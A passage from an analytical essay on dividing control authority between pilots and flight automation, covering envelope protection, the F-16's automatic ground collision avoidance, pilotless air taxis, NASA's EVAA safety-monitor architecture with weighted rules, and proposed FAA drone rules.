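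A narrower version of the argument remains. Neogi and colleagues warn that the data used to train a learning system may not cover all the conditions in which an aircraft will operate, and that the system may stop meeting its specification in conditions the data doesn't cover. No general truth about computers establishes that a pilot would do better in those conditions, but researchers could test it, for instance by giving both the same unfamiliar failures in a simulator.

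The argument also depends on pilots having the skill. The European Cockpit Association concedes that heavy reliance on automation can erode flying skills and decision-making. The working group heard the same worry from almost every group it interviewed, although few could offer direct evidence, because airlines seldom collect data on manual flying. The working group cites a 1995 study by Veillette and colleagues, who found that pilots of more automated aircraft used the controls differently from pilots of less automated ones, particularly when something had gone wrong.

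Some pilots do not use the authority they have. In about 12% of the accidents that the working group reviewed, pilots were reluctant to take control from the automation, and in more than half they had lost track of what the aircraft was doing. Dreyfus's account gives a reason to trust experts, but a captain who has spent most of her recent hours watching an autopilot may no longer be an expert at the flying she has to take over. Airlines could make pilots fly by hand more often, and Pritchett noted that an FAA safety alert encourages this.

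### Decisions that should belong to a person

Some people think a person should make certain decisions even if a machine would decide better. Armed aircraft are the clearest case. A state authorises a pilot to kill through a chain of command, and the people under attack have not consented. Software might choose targets more accurately than a pilot, but then no one would have judged that this particular person should die. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each strike, so a commander may exercise that judgement before the aircraft takes off. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower principle, that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear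 weapons.

The captain of an airliner hardly ever decides that someone should die, so anyone making the moral argument has to say which civil decisions it covers. The European Cockpit Association speaks of pilots' "unique moral responsibility as stewards" but does not separate decisions that call for moral judgement from those that call only for skill. One possible test is whether two competent pilots who agreed on all the facts could still reasonably disagree about what to do. They could disagree about whether to ditch in the sea or try for a runway beyond a town, because ditching shifts risk from people on the ground to the passengers. On this test, the moral argument supports a person's command authority over how a flight should go, but gives no reason to let that person push the aircraft past its stalling angle, since competent pilots could not reasonably disagree about whether to stall.

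Lawmakers might settle even the harder choices in advance. A legislature could decide how much risk an aircraft in trouble may impose on a town to save its passengers, and engineers could program the aircraft accordingly. Humans would still have made the moral decision, though not from the cockpit. Such a rule might also be fairer than leaving the town's safety to the values of whichever captain was flying. The pilot's claim is strongest in situations that nobody considered when writing the rule, so at its strongest the moral argument relies on unforeseen events, as the argument from resilience does.

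The association also has a more practical reason for wanting a person to decide. Airlines save money when flights leave on time and do not divert, and a captain can refuse to go, while a computer that the airline bought and configured might be less independent. But captains are employees, and the association itself complains that commercial pressure, blame and the fear of lawsuits can discourage them from acting. A regulator could require software limits that managers could not override, such as a maximum crosswind for landing. These would protect passengers from the airline more reliably in the cases they covered, but a captain would still be needed to refuse a flight that was legal but unwise.

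Most of these decisions leave at least a little time to think. A captain choosing whether to depart may have an hour, and one choosing where to land usually has minutes. A stall or an approaching mountain may leave only seconds, but people rarely disagree about what the aircraft should do then. Someone could accept the whole moral argument and still let a computer take the controls in those seconds.

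## The case for letting the machine take over when the pilot is late or wrong

Reserving the final say for the pilot in those few seconds can lead to deaths. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that the claim "the human must have final authority over the automation" is true in some contexts and false in others. The two engineers want to keep people in command, but their proposal involves trading of authority, in which control of a task passes from person to machine or back during operation. Billings's principles let only the person start such a trade, whereas Inagaki and Sheridan think safety may require that the machine can start one too.

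One reason to let the machine take over is that a pilot tends to need its help most when she is least able to ask for it. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) quotes the systems engineer William Rouse, who observed that a person with enough attention to spare for instructing and monitoring an automatic aid could probably do the task with little or no help. The laboratory results Inagaki reviews are mixed. When workload could jump without warning, people seemed to benefit less from automation they had to switch on themselves, and tired people were less likely to switch it on at all. In another experiment, people managed resources more efficiently when they chose when to use the automation. The case for letting the machine take over without being asked therefore applies mainly to sudden emergencies.

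### Failing to act

Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish two ways a person can go wrong. She can fail to do something the situation requires, like a driver who does not brake when the car ahead slows sharply. She can also do something the situation rules out, like a driver who moves into the path of a faster car. They worked out the probabilities for cars, but both can happen in flight. A pilot can fail to pull up to avoid a mountain, or can pull up so hard that the wing stalls.

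For the first case, they imagine a computer that makes two checks. It classes the situation as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, checks whether the driver is already responding. If it detects no response, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes. Either check can go wrong, so the notation puts the computer's verdict in quotation marks and the truth without them:

- **U** means that the situation is unsafe, and **"U"** that the computer classes it as unsafe.
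- **NA** means that the person is taking no action, and **"NA"** that the computer detects no action.
- **IA** means that the person initiates the right action.
- **P(x|y)** is the probability of x, given y.

When the situation is unsafe and the person is doing nothing, the probability of preventing an accident is then:

With a warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

With automatic action: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

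A warning system and an automatic one both have to recognise the danger and the pilot's lack of response. The warning must also get the pilot to act correctly and in time. Automatic action removes that requirement, so it prevents at least as many accidents as the warning, provided that the automatic manoeuvre works.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft is heading for a mountain. The computer recognises the danger with probability 0.99 and the pilot's inaction with probability 0.99, and a warned pilot pulls up in time with probability 0.7. A warning prevents the crash with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.7, or about 0.69. Automatic action prevents it with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. Multiplying the two checks assumes that they fail independently, but the second figure would be between 0.98 and 0.99 even if their failures were related. The pilot's response matters far more,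 and if she is unconscious, a warning cannot prevent the crash.

### The cost of false detections

The computer will also classify some safe situations as unsafe. If S is a safe situation, the probability that the computer intervenes when the pilot is rightly doing nothing is P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). The second check gives almost no protection against this error, because it gives the same reading for a pilot who has no reason to pull up as for one who should have pulled up but didn't.

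Real danger is rare, so even a small error rate can produce mostly false interventions. Suppose a pilot fails to respond to real danger on 1 occasion in 100,000, and the computer wrongly detects danger on 1 safe occasion in 10,000. Over 100,000 occasions, the computer would intervene correctly about once and falsely about ten times. About ten in eleven interventions would be false, even though the computer would classify 99.99% of safe occasions correctly.

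Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a false intervention does. A false warning is annoying and erodes trust, but Inagaki and Sheridan note that needless automatic braking can cause a collision from behind. On the invented numbers, automatic action prevents about 0.29 more crashes than a warning for every ten false interventions. If false warnings do no harm, automatic action results in fewer crashes overall only when fewer than about 3 in 100 false interventions end in a crash. An unneeded climb would easily meet that condition in empty sky, but might not if it took the aircraft into other traffic.

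Real systems can be just as lopsided. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* examined software that takes control of light aircraft to keep them from hitting the ground. The software gave protection in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But when the researchers ran it against recorded tracks from more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened needlessly on over 30% of them, especially around airports. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, report few needless interventions when an aircraft flew with NASA's software, including near airports. Their trial covered only 53 flights, and the two groups may have tested different versions of the software.

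A computer can make fewer false detections if it waits for more data. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting makes a warning less useful, because it leaves the person less time to react. A computer that acts automatically can wait much longer, because no one has to react afterwards.

### An engine failure on the runway

A one-second delay can matter more at some points in a takeoff than at others. Before each takeoff, the crew know a decision speed, V1, which depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. If it fails once the aircraft has reached V1, the pilot should continue the takeoff on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. Near V1, the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop and, if so, pull back the throttles.

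In 2000, Inagaki modelled the decision to continue or reject a takeoff after an engine alert. At the time, the pilot usually bore full responsibility for this decision, and needless rejected takeoffs were ending in runway overruns every year. In the model, the engine sensor can give a false alert. The pilot can misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike may produce similar symptoms, and may hesitate when unsure whether the alert is true. Wrong and late decisions cause losses that vary with the situation. Inagaki compared ways of assigning authority by calculating the expected loss after an alert.

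He concluded that neither the pilot nor the computer should always make the decision. Far below V1, the pilot should have authority. Very close to V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances. This pattern makes sense because delay becomes more dangerous as the aircraft speeds up. At low speed, a pilot has time to question a doubtful alert and still stop easily. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 77 metres of runway every second, so hesitating for two seconds can use up the distance it needs to stop.

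Inagaki also considered whether a better display could let the pilot keep authority throughout. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to translate it under pressure. Inagaki reports that a display showing only "Go" or "Abort" did better in his model. But when he and two colleagues tested the idea in an experiment, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority did.

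His proof holds for the model, and the exact speed at which authority should pass to the computer depends on losses and error rates that would need estimating for each aircraft. The proof still counts against any rule that gives one party final authority at every speed. A defender of the pilot could reply that changing authority halfway down the runway gives the crew one more thing to track, and Inagaki himself warns that such automation can surprise its users.

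### Hard and soft limits

In Inagaki and Sheridan's second case, the person is already doing something dangerous, and the computer can warn, resist or block her. Airliners offer examples of both resistance and blocking when a pilot pulls back hard to clear a ridge and the wing approaches its stalling angle.

On an Airbus with hard protection, the sidestick sends the pilot's request to the flight control computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers compare the angle of attack with a fixed limit. When the angle nears that limit, the stick's position starts to set the angle of attack directly, and holding the stick fully back gives the largest angle the computers allow. The crew can exceed the limit only by taking a separate action to switch the aircraft to a different set of control rules.

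Boeing chose soft protection for the 777. As the aircraft nears a limit, the computers make the controls heavier, so the pilot can feel that something is wrong. The aircraft stays within the limit if she stops pulling, but she can still exceed it by pulling with enough extra force.

The probabilities resemble those of the first case. Let A mean that the person is taking the dangerous action, and BO that she breaks it off. Hard protection prevents the accident with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|U), while soft protection adds a third factor, P(BO|soft protection). If the first two factors are 0.99 each and a pilot breaks off 8 times in 10 when the controls get heavier, the probability is about 0.98 with hard protection and 0.78 with soft. In a car, the computer may have to infer an intended lane change from glances in the mirror, which makes the first factor doubtful. A flight computer can measure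 the stick directly, so most of the doubt is about whether it has judged the danger correctly.

When the computer has judged wrongly, hard and soft protection intervene equally often, but the pilot can override only soft protection. Inagaki and Sheridan add that such errors are difficult to eliminate, because engineers prefer false alarms to missed dangers and no single threshold suits people of different skill. Which kind of protection works better therefore depends on whether pilots override the computer mostly when it is wrong or mostly when it is right.

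Two flights illustrate the disagreement over hard limits. In 1985, a Boeing 747 fell out of control from 41,000 feet near San Francisco after an engine failure, and the captain regained control at 9,500 feet (Inagaki, 2005, *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*). The recovery put an estimated 5.5 g on the aircraft, more than twice its design limit, and damaged the tail. Critics of hard limits argue that a computer would have forbidden the pull that saved everyone. Airbus replied that its A320 would never have entered the dive, because the protections would have kept it level. In 2009, an A320 that had lost both engines came down on the Hudson River in New York. Its protection kept the captain from reaching the highest possible angle of attack, but US investigators noted that it also let him hold the stick fully back without risk of a stall. Airbus argues more generally that pilots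 can react faster and harder when they don't have to worry about overdoing it.

People may resist hard limits even when the limits work. In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but they did not fully accept a computer that blocked a lane change. They were not reacting to computer errors, because the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but dislike being stopped from doing what they want.

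That conjecture suggests a milder intervention, in which the machine completes the pilot's own action. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, heard a ground warning, pulled up and applied maximum thrust. But they forgot to retract the speed brakes, wing panels they had extended to descend faster, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. It would have served the crew's latest intention, since hardly any pilot would want maximum thrust and speed brakes together.

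### The fighter that pulls itself up

The US Air Force has gone further with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which it began using on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system is meant for a pilot who has lost consciousness, become disoriented or fixed her attention elsewhere while a working aircraft heads for the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers. The takeover has five steps:

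1. The computer continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile that it builds from stored elevation data.
2. As a collision becomes possible, two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other. The system also prompts the pilot to pull up, and if she does so hard enough, it leaves her in control.
3. If she does not, the autopilot takes over at the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile, as Thuloweit, in *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.
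4. During the recovery, the pilot cannot steer the aircraft in roll or yaw.
5. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the computer returns control to the pilot.

The fourth step locks the pilot out of only roll and yaw, according to an entry by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. The pilot may still pull up harder, as far as the limit on angle of attack, and can cancel the whole manoeuvre with a switch on the stick or by pushing with 19 pounds of force. These details reconcile two seemingly conflicting descriptions in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), where NASA's Skoog says that the step locks the pilot out and Lockheed Martin says that the pilot can override it.

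The developers first made the computer easier to override, because pilots insisted on having final authority, but test flights changed the developers' minds. Skoog recalled that a mistaken input lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet, and even a slight one could take it below the minimum altitude. The final design still lets a pilot overrule the computer, but only deliberately, so a disoriented pilot who moves the stick the wrong way will not steer the aircraft into the ground.

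### Waiting until the last moment

Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so a ground collision avoidance system that intervened early would be useless to them. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks avoiding nuisance above recovering the aircraft. The designers therefore accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes so that it would leave pilots alone when nothing was wrong.

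To find out what pilots would consider a nuisance, testers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the pilots also rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The testers then measured the "nuisance budget", the time between the point at which a takeover would stop being a nuisance and the last point at which the hardest possible recovery would just clear the ground. The automatic recovery has to begin within this interval. Earlier projects had used height above the ground instead of time.

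Aviation Today (2018) reported that tests put the last point at which an alert pilot would react at about 1.5 seconds before the end of a dive. This helps with the problem of false detections. For most of a flight, a pilot's inaction is not evidence of a problem, because there is usually no reason to act. But an alert pilot would already have pulled up by that point in a dive, so inaction then is good evidence that something is wrong with her. Airliner crews get much earlier warnings, typically 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact according to Inagaki. That gives a conscious crew a fair chance to respond, but a fighter flying low among hills would set off such early warnings constantly.

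The 15 test pilots whom Lyons and colleagues interviewed trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also liked the arrowheads, which let them see a takeover coming, and the recovery maneuver, which they had learned in training. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots could trust the system too much. Those who expect it to save them might fly more aggressively, and might even use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can get.

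### The record so far

In May 2016, a student pilot training in Arizona passed out during a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor, who saw no way the student could wake in time, called on him to recover. The aircraft's automatic recovery system rolled it upright and began the climb. The student woke during the recovery and pulled harder, which the system's partial lock-out of his controls allowed.

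Aviation Week reported in May 2021 that the system had saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. Lockheed Martin now credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, apparently an earlier count. F-22 fighters carry a different version, for which the Air Force Safety Center counts three further saves and Lockheed Martin only one, according to EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’*. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot heard the warning and recovered without a takeover.

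Counting a save requires judging what the pilot would otherwise have done, which is easy for an unconscious pilot and harder for a disoriented one. Even so, the F-16 total has already passed the Air Force's forecast of 10 lives saved over the fleet's remaining service, which Airman Magazine reported when the count stood at four. The magazine also reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. These figures strongly support automatic action in a fighter. They are weaker evidence for airliners, whose crews rarely black out or dive towards hills. Aviation Today found in 2018 that neither Boeing nor Airbus planned to fit such a system.

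### Whether the pilot is still in command

The takeover is agreed beforehand and lasts seconds, with one manoeuvre for one purpose. During that time, the computer has control authority over the aircraft's path, while the pilot keeps command authority over the mission and decides what to do next. This is the reply to defenders of the pilot, who may object that someone whom a computer can lock out is no longer in command.

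Prior agreement matters most to Inagaki. He argues that a machine may take life-saving action without an order if the operator has approved such actions in advance. F-16 pilots come close to meeting this condition. Thuloweit reports that one squadron briefs its pilots on the system and has them check that it is on before takeoff, and pilots can turn it off. A military pilot's agreement is not entirely free, but she knows what the computer may do and when.

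The three conditions are not enough unless the pilot can also cancel the automatic action quickly. The stall protection on the Qantas flight also acted briefly, for one purpose and by rules fixed in advance, but the captain had no quick way to cancel it. An F-16 pilot can do so with the switch on the stick. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a recent paper on automatic recovery, treats letting the pilot intervene as a safety requirement. It lists this as part of "do no harm", alongside protecting the pilot and the airframe and keeping the aircraft controllable.

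Even a long takeover can leave final authority with people if they can take back control. Garmin's emergency system for light aircraft can choose an airport, fly there and land. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes the system's first use in a real emergency, when it engaged automatically after a twin-engine turboprop lost safe cabin pressure. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were fully conscious. They chose to leave the system in control because they faced cloud, mountains and ice, and it landed the aircraft near Denver.

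## The case for aircraft that no pilot can override

Garmin's system lets pilots take back control. Some companies developing air taxis think this ability is itself a hazard, and they want small passenger aircraft to fly with no pilot who could step in. In their view, people exercise authority before the flight, by choosing the routes and writing the rules the aircraft will follow.

### Why a backup pilot might not help

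Acubed, an Airbus innovation unit, took this approach with Vahana, a self-piloted air taxi. Acubed's *Why Direct to Autonomy* starts from research on attention. In 1948, Mackworth studied the "vigilance decrement", the way attention fades when people watch for something that rarely happens. In 1996, Endsley found that relying too much on automation may leave operators less aware of what is going on. Acubed expects the problem to be worse in the air than on the road. A driver constantly meets other cars and pedestrians, but a pilot supervising a capable aircraft may have nothing to respond to for hours.

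A backup pilot also makes the aircraft harder to design. It has to show her its planned actions, limits and warnings early enough for her to use them, and let her take over at any moment. Acubed attributes the fatal Uber crash in Tempe to the safety driver's difficulty switching from watching to acting, although Uber's engineers had also left the car unable to brake hard by itself. With no backup pilot, engineers can leave out the handover and the displays that support it. To compensate, Acubed would limit its air taxis to short trips between a few landing sites with controlled access, on routes that engineers had studied in advance.

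Acubed accepts that no designer can foresee everything, which was Billings's main reason for keeping pilots in charge. But it draws the opposite conclusion, because a person needed only for very rare events will be badly prepared for them. In terms of the earlier comparison between pilots and computers, Acubed is arguing that *r*, the share of the computer's fatal mistakes that a pilot would catch, is low. However, removing the pilot reduces *r* to zero and does not prevent unforeseen events. Acubed's argument therefore depends on restricted routes making such events rare, which is more plausible for a ten-minute flight between two rooftops than for an ocean crossing.

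A safety pilot also raises operating costs and takes up useful load, as Acubed acknowledges. Marc Ausman of the aircraft company Airflow would still start with pilots and use the data from their flights to develop autonomy later, according to Revolution.Aero's *Drop the pilot or 'keep skin in the game?'*. Acubed's own head of flight test, Paul Smith, suggested combining a pilot with AI for early trials.

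### Lost links and remote pilots

A company could instead put the pilot on the ground. Luuk van Dijk, founder of the Swiss flight-software company Daedalean, gave Revolution.Aero two reasons for doubting that this would work. The first is that radio links fail, so the aircraft needs enough autonomy to cope alone when that happens. Van Dijk argues that if this autonomy is good enough, the aircraft can complete the whole trip without a remote pilot.

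That does not follow. The same software could be an adequate backup but a dreadful sole pilot, because a backup has to work only on the few flights when the link fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the link fails on 1 flight in 1,000 and the computer makes a fatal mistake on 1 flight in 10,000. If a remote pilot catches every such mistake while the link is working, the aircraft crashes on 1 flight in 10 million. Without the pilot, it crashes on 1 in 10,000. Van Dijk's argument is stronger if remote pilots catch few mistakes, since a pilot who caught only half of them would roughly halve the crash rate.

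Van Dijk's second reason is that he would hesitate to board an aircraft that a pilot was flying from the ground, because she would have no "skin in the game". Sharing the passengers' danger does give a pilot a reason to be careful, but the computer and the engineers who programmed it do not share that danger either. His objection is therefore at most a reason to want a pilot on board, and not a reason to replace a remote pilot with software.

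Acubed and its competitor Wisk would both leave much of the command authority with people on the ground, but nobody could take over the controls in the last seconds before a collision. Acubed's ground operators would review flight plans, send the aircraft its flight path and deal with air traffic control, while the aircraft followed the path and avoided hazards. Jonathan Lovegren, Wisk's head of autonomy, told the magazine FLYING that Wisk's aircraft would make immediate safety decisions while a person on the ground monitored the flight and directed where it went.

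### Inside NASA's architecture

An aircraft that avoids hazards by itself will sometimes face two at once. The F-16's recovery system protects against hitting the ground, but a pilotless aircraft must also avoid other traffic, stay out of closed airspace and find somewhere to land if its engine fails. NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture, or EVAA, is software for choosing between these demands.

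NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture extends runtime assurance from a single monitor to several, one for each hazard, much as a pilot looks at the terrain and then at the traffic. Mark Skoog, who led the project, told Aviation Week that a single program with all the safety checks would become as difficult to certify as the artificial intelligence it was supposed to restrain. In *Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy*, Skoog limits each module to one safety function. According to NASA's *Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture Project*, predictable safety software has higher authority than the parts that learn, so the learning parts can meet a lower standard of certification.

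Each monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a safety boundary. If it is, the monitor calculates how serious the consequence would be if it were not given control, using weights from a replaceable set of "rules of behavior". A selector that NASA calls the "moral compass" compares these results and gives control to the monitor with the most serious consequence. In the design Hook and Skoog describe in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, the chosen monitor then requests a manoeuvre, and another component translates the request into commands for an ordinary autopilot. The design also includes an "integrity manager" that checks whether the system is healthy and its data are consistent, which might have helped on the Qantas flight. Once the danger has passed, control returns to whatever was flying the aircraft before.

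The moral compass finds the largest number and does no moral reasoning of its own, because the moral judgements are in the weights. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* gives the intended order of priority as human safety, then property, then the mission. In some circumstances the software may let a drone be damaged or destroyed to avoid a piloted aircraft.

In a hypothetical case, a delivery drone is flying up a valley, with a hillside ahead to its left and a light aircraft approaching from its right. The drone is about to enter a zone over the hillside that the nearby town wants to keep quiet. Each monitor multiplies the probability of a harm by its weight. The numbers here are invented.

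| Monitor | Harm if it does not get control | Probability | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | The drone hits the hillside | 0.9 | 10 | 9 |
| Traffic | The drone hits the light aircraft | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Airspace | The drone enters the quiet zone | 1.0 | 5 | 5 |

The traffic monitor has the highest score, so it takes control and turns the drone left, away from the light aircraft. The drone will probably hit the hillside, but the people in the light aircraft are safe. If the town raises the weight for entering its quiet zone from 5 to 60, the software still works as designed, but the airspace monitor's score rises to 60 and that monitor takes control instead. It turns the drone right, out of the zone, with a 1 in 20 chance of hitting the light aircraft.

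### Results from the simulator

NASA planned to fly EVAA on the HQ-90, a vertical-takeoff drone weighing about 120 pounds, but says the Covid-19 pandemic kept the team from completing the flight tests. The main results therefore come from simulators, where the software avoided mid-air collisions at a rate that greatly exceeded the standards then being considered for small drones.

The team also evaluated the forced-landing system, partly by inspecting sites in the field. NASA reports that in rural and wilderness areas, the system was at least as safe as a human pilot who could see the drone. Forced landings are much harder in a city, where an air taxi would spend much of its time. These results also concern individual monitors, not the moral compass's choices when monitors conflict. As noted earlier, EVAA's ground monitor would have intervened needlessly on over 30% of recorded flights. This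 is more worrying for a pilotless aircraft, because nobody on board could cancel a false recovery near an airport.

Warwick reports in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* that NASA later delivered the software to several other agencies for possible use on military and civil aircraft.

### Problems with a single score

The town's change shows one danger of putting different harms on a single scale. Noise can outrank a risk to life if it is given enough weight. NASA's order of priority suggests comparing risks to people first and considering other harms only when those risks are equal. But if the order were strict, the slightest risk to a person would outweigh the certain loss of the aircraft. The rule would also forbid a drone from ever taking off, since every flight carries some risk to people below. Engineers would need to set a threshold below which such risks did not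 count, and choosing it would again mean weighing lives against other things.

The scores also depend on probabilities. If the traffic monitor had overstated the risk of collision tenfold, its correct score would be 5, not 50. The terrain monitor should then have had control, and the system would have sacrificed the drone because of one monitor's error. Designers often assume the worst to be safe, but in this architecture a monitor with more pessimistic estimates than the others can wrongly take control from them.

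A different problem arises because the moral compass chooses between monitors, not between all the manoeuvres the aircraft could make. Go back to the original weights, and suppose the drone can also climb. Climbing would cut the risk of hitting the hillside to 0.1 and the risk of hitting the light aircraft to 0.002, though the drone would still enter the quiet zone. Adding up the three expected harms gives these totals:

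- **Turning left:** 9 for the hillside and 5 for the quiet zone, or 14.
- **Turning right:** 50 for the light aircraft.
- **Climbing:** 1 for the hillside, 2 for the light aircraft and 5 for the quiet zone, or 8.

Climbing is the best choice, but no monitor selects it. The traffic monitor selects the left turn because it removes the risk of collision entirely, and the other two select the right turn for similar reasons.

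Skoog recognises that monitors can conflict and says that something has to decide between them. Switching quickly between monitors would help in some cases. Once the light aircraft had passed, the traffic monitor's score would fall and the terrain monitor could take over, perhaps in time to miss the hill. A program that compared every manoeuvre against every hazard would find the climb, but it would be the large, complex monitor that NASA set out to avoid. The architecture misses some good manoeuvres so that engineers can check its parts one at a time.

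### Who may set the weights

Skoog told Aviation Week that NASA's architecture does not set the weights. They would come from "a regulator or whoever has authority" over the place where the aircraft flies. He compared today's remote link to holding a child's hand near a road, and autonomous flight to giving a teenager the car keys once she has shown that she follows the rules. NASA's tests would similarly put the aircraft through many dangerous situations to see whether it kept to its rules of behavior, though they could not show whether those rules were the right ones.

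The operator could set them. It knows its aircraft well and can reasonably decide how much a late parcel matters to it. But it also earns money by completing deliveries, and the people under the flight path would be relying on it to weigh their safety fairly. They haven't agreed to this, and most will never know which company's drone is overhead.

A regulator has a better claim. It answers to lawmakers, which is the closest people on the ground can come to consenting. It can also solve the kind of coordination problem Raz had in mind, because drones from different companies need compatible rules when they meet. However, a national regulator may know little about a particular neighbourhood. The podcast's host suggested that a drone flying in from the Oklahoma countryside could load the local authority's privacy and noise rules when it reached Tulsa. Skoog's project had met worries about disturbing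 wild animals, and he responded by building that concern into the rules as well.

Local people know what they want to protect, and they have to live with the noise. But a town that gives its own airspace a very high weight may push the traffic over its neighbours, who had no vote. In the valley example, the town's preference also endangered people in an aircraft that was only passing by. Both problems suggest that a regulator should set the weights for harm to people and communities should set the rest, up to a limit that prevents quiet from outweighing a life.

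### Avoiding a choice between victims

The hardest weights to set are those that determine who gets hurt. Van Dijk thinks engineers should mostly avoid needing them. He told FLYING that no aircraft should have to decide whom to kill on each landing, and that human pilots rarely get to make a balanced choice between two bad options. A computer can keep an emergency plan ready throughout the flight, whereas a pilot has to notice the failure, run a checklist and then come up with options. An aircraft can also turn in more directions than a car, and can avoid anything it can see.

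Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Manchester, would program an "ethical ordering" instead. His example is a crippled aircraft that can land in a car park beside a school full of children, in a field full of animals or on an empty road. The ordering puts human life first, then animal life, then property, so the aircraft chooses the road. The example is easy because one option has no victims. If a school bus appeared on the road, a case FLYING raises, landing on the road or in the car park would endanger people. The ordering would not settle the choice between them without more information, such as how many people were at risk and how likely each was to die.

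Van Dijk's approach would make such emergencies rarer. A planner could refuse any flight that would not have an empty landing site within reach at every point on its route. But the choice of route also affects who is in danger. Flying along a river instead of over a suburb moves a small risk from residents to people in boats. Engineers can avoid most forced choices between identifiable victims this way, and spreading a tiny risk over many people is morally easier than choosing between two people in sight. They still have to decide who will bear the risk, but they do so earlier, when they plan the routes.

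### What regulators allow

In its proposed Part 108, the FAA makes some of these decisions for drones. The rule would sort flights over people into five categories by population density, with tighter restrictions where more people live, and would ban flights over large open-air gatherings, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds loaded and fly no higher than 400 feet. They could not carry people, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025).

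The proposal would require operators that need a full certificate, for example because of the size of their drones or fleets, to have the operations supervisor and flight coordinator described earlier. The coordinator would "intervene to ensure safe conditions, if necessary", but probably not by flying the drone. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) says the proposal rules out manual control in practice, because coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems. This is close to the division of authority that Acubed wanted for air taxis. Critics told the FAA that the proposal would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots. The drone company DroneUp "unequivocally opposes" dropping the remote pilot and calls the coordinator's title ambiguous.

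CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, describes a shift of responsibility from individual pilots to the companies that operate the drones. It also criticises the proposed use of population density to decide which drones must detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Although density is a good guide to how many people a falling drone might hit, it doesn't reliably show how many aircraft are nearby, since a crop duster may be working low over an almost empty county. Under the proposal, drones would yield to any piloted aircraft that broadcasts its position, but could have right of way over some that do not. This amounts to a regulator setting a rule of behaviour, and groups representing balloonists and agricultural pilots have objected to it.

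The FAA's proposed rule, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), received 1,025,014 public comments, according to the official record. The agency reopened comments on right of way and collision avoidance in January 2026. The rule is not yet final, according to AVweb, so its roles and restrictions could change.

China has already approved pilotless flights with passengers. In 2025 its aviation regulator granted an operating certificate to Hey Airlines, a joint venture in Hefei that flies the EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft made by EHang. An executive quoted by Yan (2026) in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* said that EHang had completed more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights there by September 2026. It is less clear whether the service is fully commercial. Moran (2026), in *The flying taxi has been "five years away"*, wrote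 in July that sightseeing tickets for such aircraft were already on sale in two Chinese cities. But in September the executive still spoke of commercial operations as being in the future, and Yang (2026), reporting for China Youth Net, described the Hefei service as a trial.

In November 2026, the same model flew a passenger 380 metres along a runway in Yamanashi, Japan, on a pre-programmed route, according to Africanews' *Japan* (2026). It still faces regulatory and safety hurdles before commercial flights can begin there.

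## The case for dividing authority within a team of people and machines

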